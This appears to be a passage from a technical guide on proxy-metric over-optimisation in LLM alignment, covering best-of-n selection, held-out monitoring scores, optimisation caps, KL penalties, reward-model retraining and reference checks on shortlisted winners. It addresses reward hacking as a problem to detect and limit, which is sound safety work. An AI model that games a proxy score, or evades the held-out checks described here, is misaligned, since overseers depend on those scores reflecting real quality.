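With best-of-n, you can run a similar test before the search. Gui and colleagues subtract the average reference value of all candidates from that of the top-scoring ones. A negative difference predicted where a limit on $n$ would help, with an AUC of 0.983. Ordinary rank accuracy did almost as well at 0.972, and the gap between the two AUCs was not significant, so ranking tests can also be useful here. Only nine of the 130 test cases were positive, so the comparison is rather imprecise.

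To test a metric for a search over $n$ candidates, you need to check roughly the top $1/n$ of scores, and finding enough of those takes many more than $n$ candidates with known reference values. Checking a larger fraction can hide the failure. In the 1,000-candidate example, the top eighth by score has an average percentile of 90, so the metric would pass easily, although the highest-scoring of 500 candidates has an average percentile of only 8.

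A second score that works differently, monitored but never optimised, can help detect this failure. Some gap between the two scores is normal, but it is a warning sign if the second falls while the first rises. For example, if both scores have a correlation of 0.6 with the reference and their errors are independent, the best of 100 candidates on the first score will be 2.5 standard deviations above the mean on that score but only 0.9 above it on the second.

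The second score is useful only if it can stay low while the optimised score rises. Cloos and colleagues optimised pairs of measures together on the Siegel data and found that a high angular Procrustes score guarantees a high CKA, but not the reverse. Procrustes would therefore be a good check on a search that maximises CKA, but CKA would be a poor check on one that maximises Procrustes. The held-back score also stops being independent if you repeatedly use it to choose which runs to keep, because it then becomes part of the objective.

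You can cap the search by limiting the number of candidates, the number of steps or the distance from the starting point. Gui and colleagues used half of the data to choose a cap for each combination of task and reward model, then tested the caps on the other half. Compared with always using 32 answers, the caps raised correctness by 0.9 percentage points on average, and by 9.2 points in the six combinations with bad top scores. A softer selection rule did about equally well.

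In Gao and colleagues' experiments, penalising KL divergence had much the same effect as stopping early. It didn't improve the reference reward at the same distance, although they warn that this may depend on the training settings. The choice of search method can also limit over-optimisation. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) shows that best-of-n avoids the most severe failures of KL-penalised training for a broad class of reward distributions.

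A cap on optimisation prevents real improvement when the score would have stayed reliable beyond it, and you need reference values to choose the cap well. Even with a cap, noise still makes the winner's score overstate the gain.

If the metric is learned, you can instead collect reference values for the optimised candidates, retrain the metric and continue optimising. Under simplifying assumptions, Gao and colleagues calculate that splitting a reinforcement-learning run of total distance $d$ into $k$ such rounds adds $\beta d\ln k$ to the final reward, where $\beta$ comes from their reinforcement-learning formula. Retraining reduces the later fall but not the regressional part.

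**Checking the winners against the reference** is often feasible even when the reference takes a lot of compute, because there are few winners. It works better to use the score to make a shortlist and the reference to choose from it. In the 1,000-candidate example, the top ten by score are the five worst candidates and the five best, so computing the reference for all ten finds the best candidate in the pool.

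A shortlist doesn't help if all its members share the same flaw, which is likely when a search produces many small variations on one candidate. Taking winners from several independent runs reduces this risk. If the reference is noisy, choosing the candidate with the highest value overstates its quality, as before. Measuring the final choice again on fresh tokens or with new raters corrects for this. A few good results don't show that a loop is safe to run unattended. If 20 independent winners all pass, the true failure rate could still be as high as 14%, with 95% confidence.
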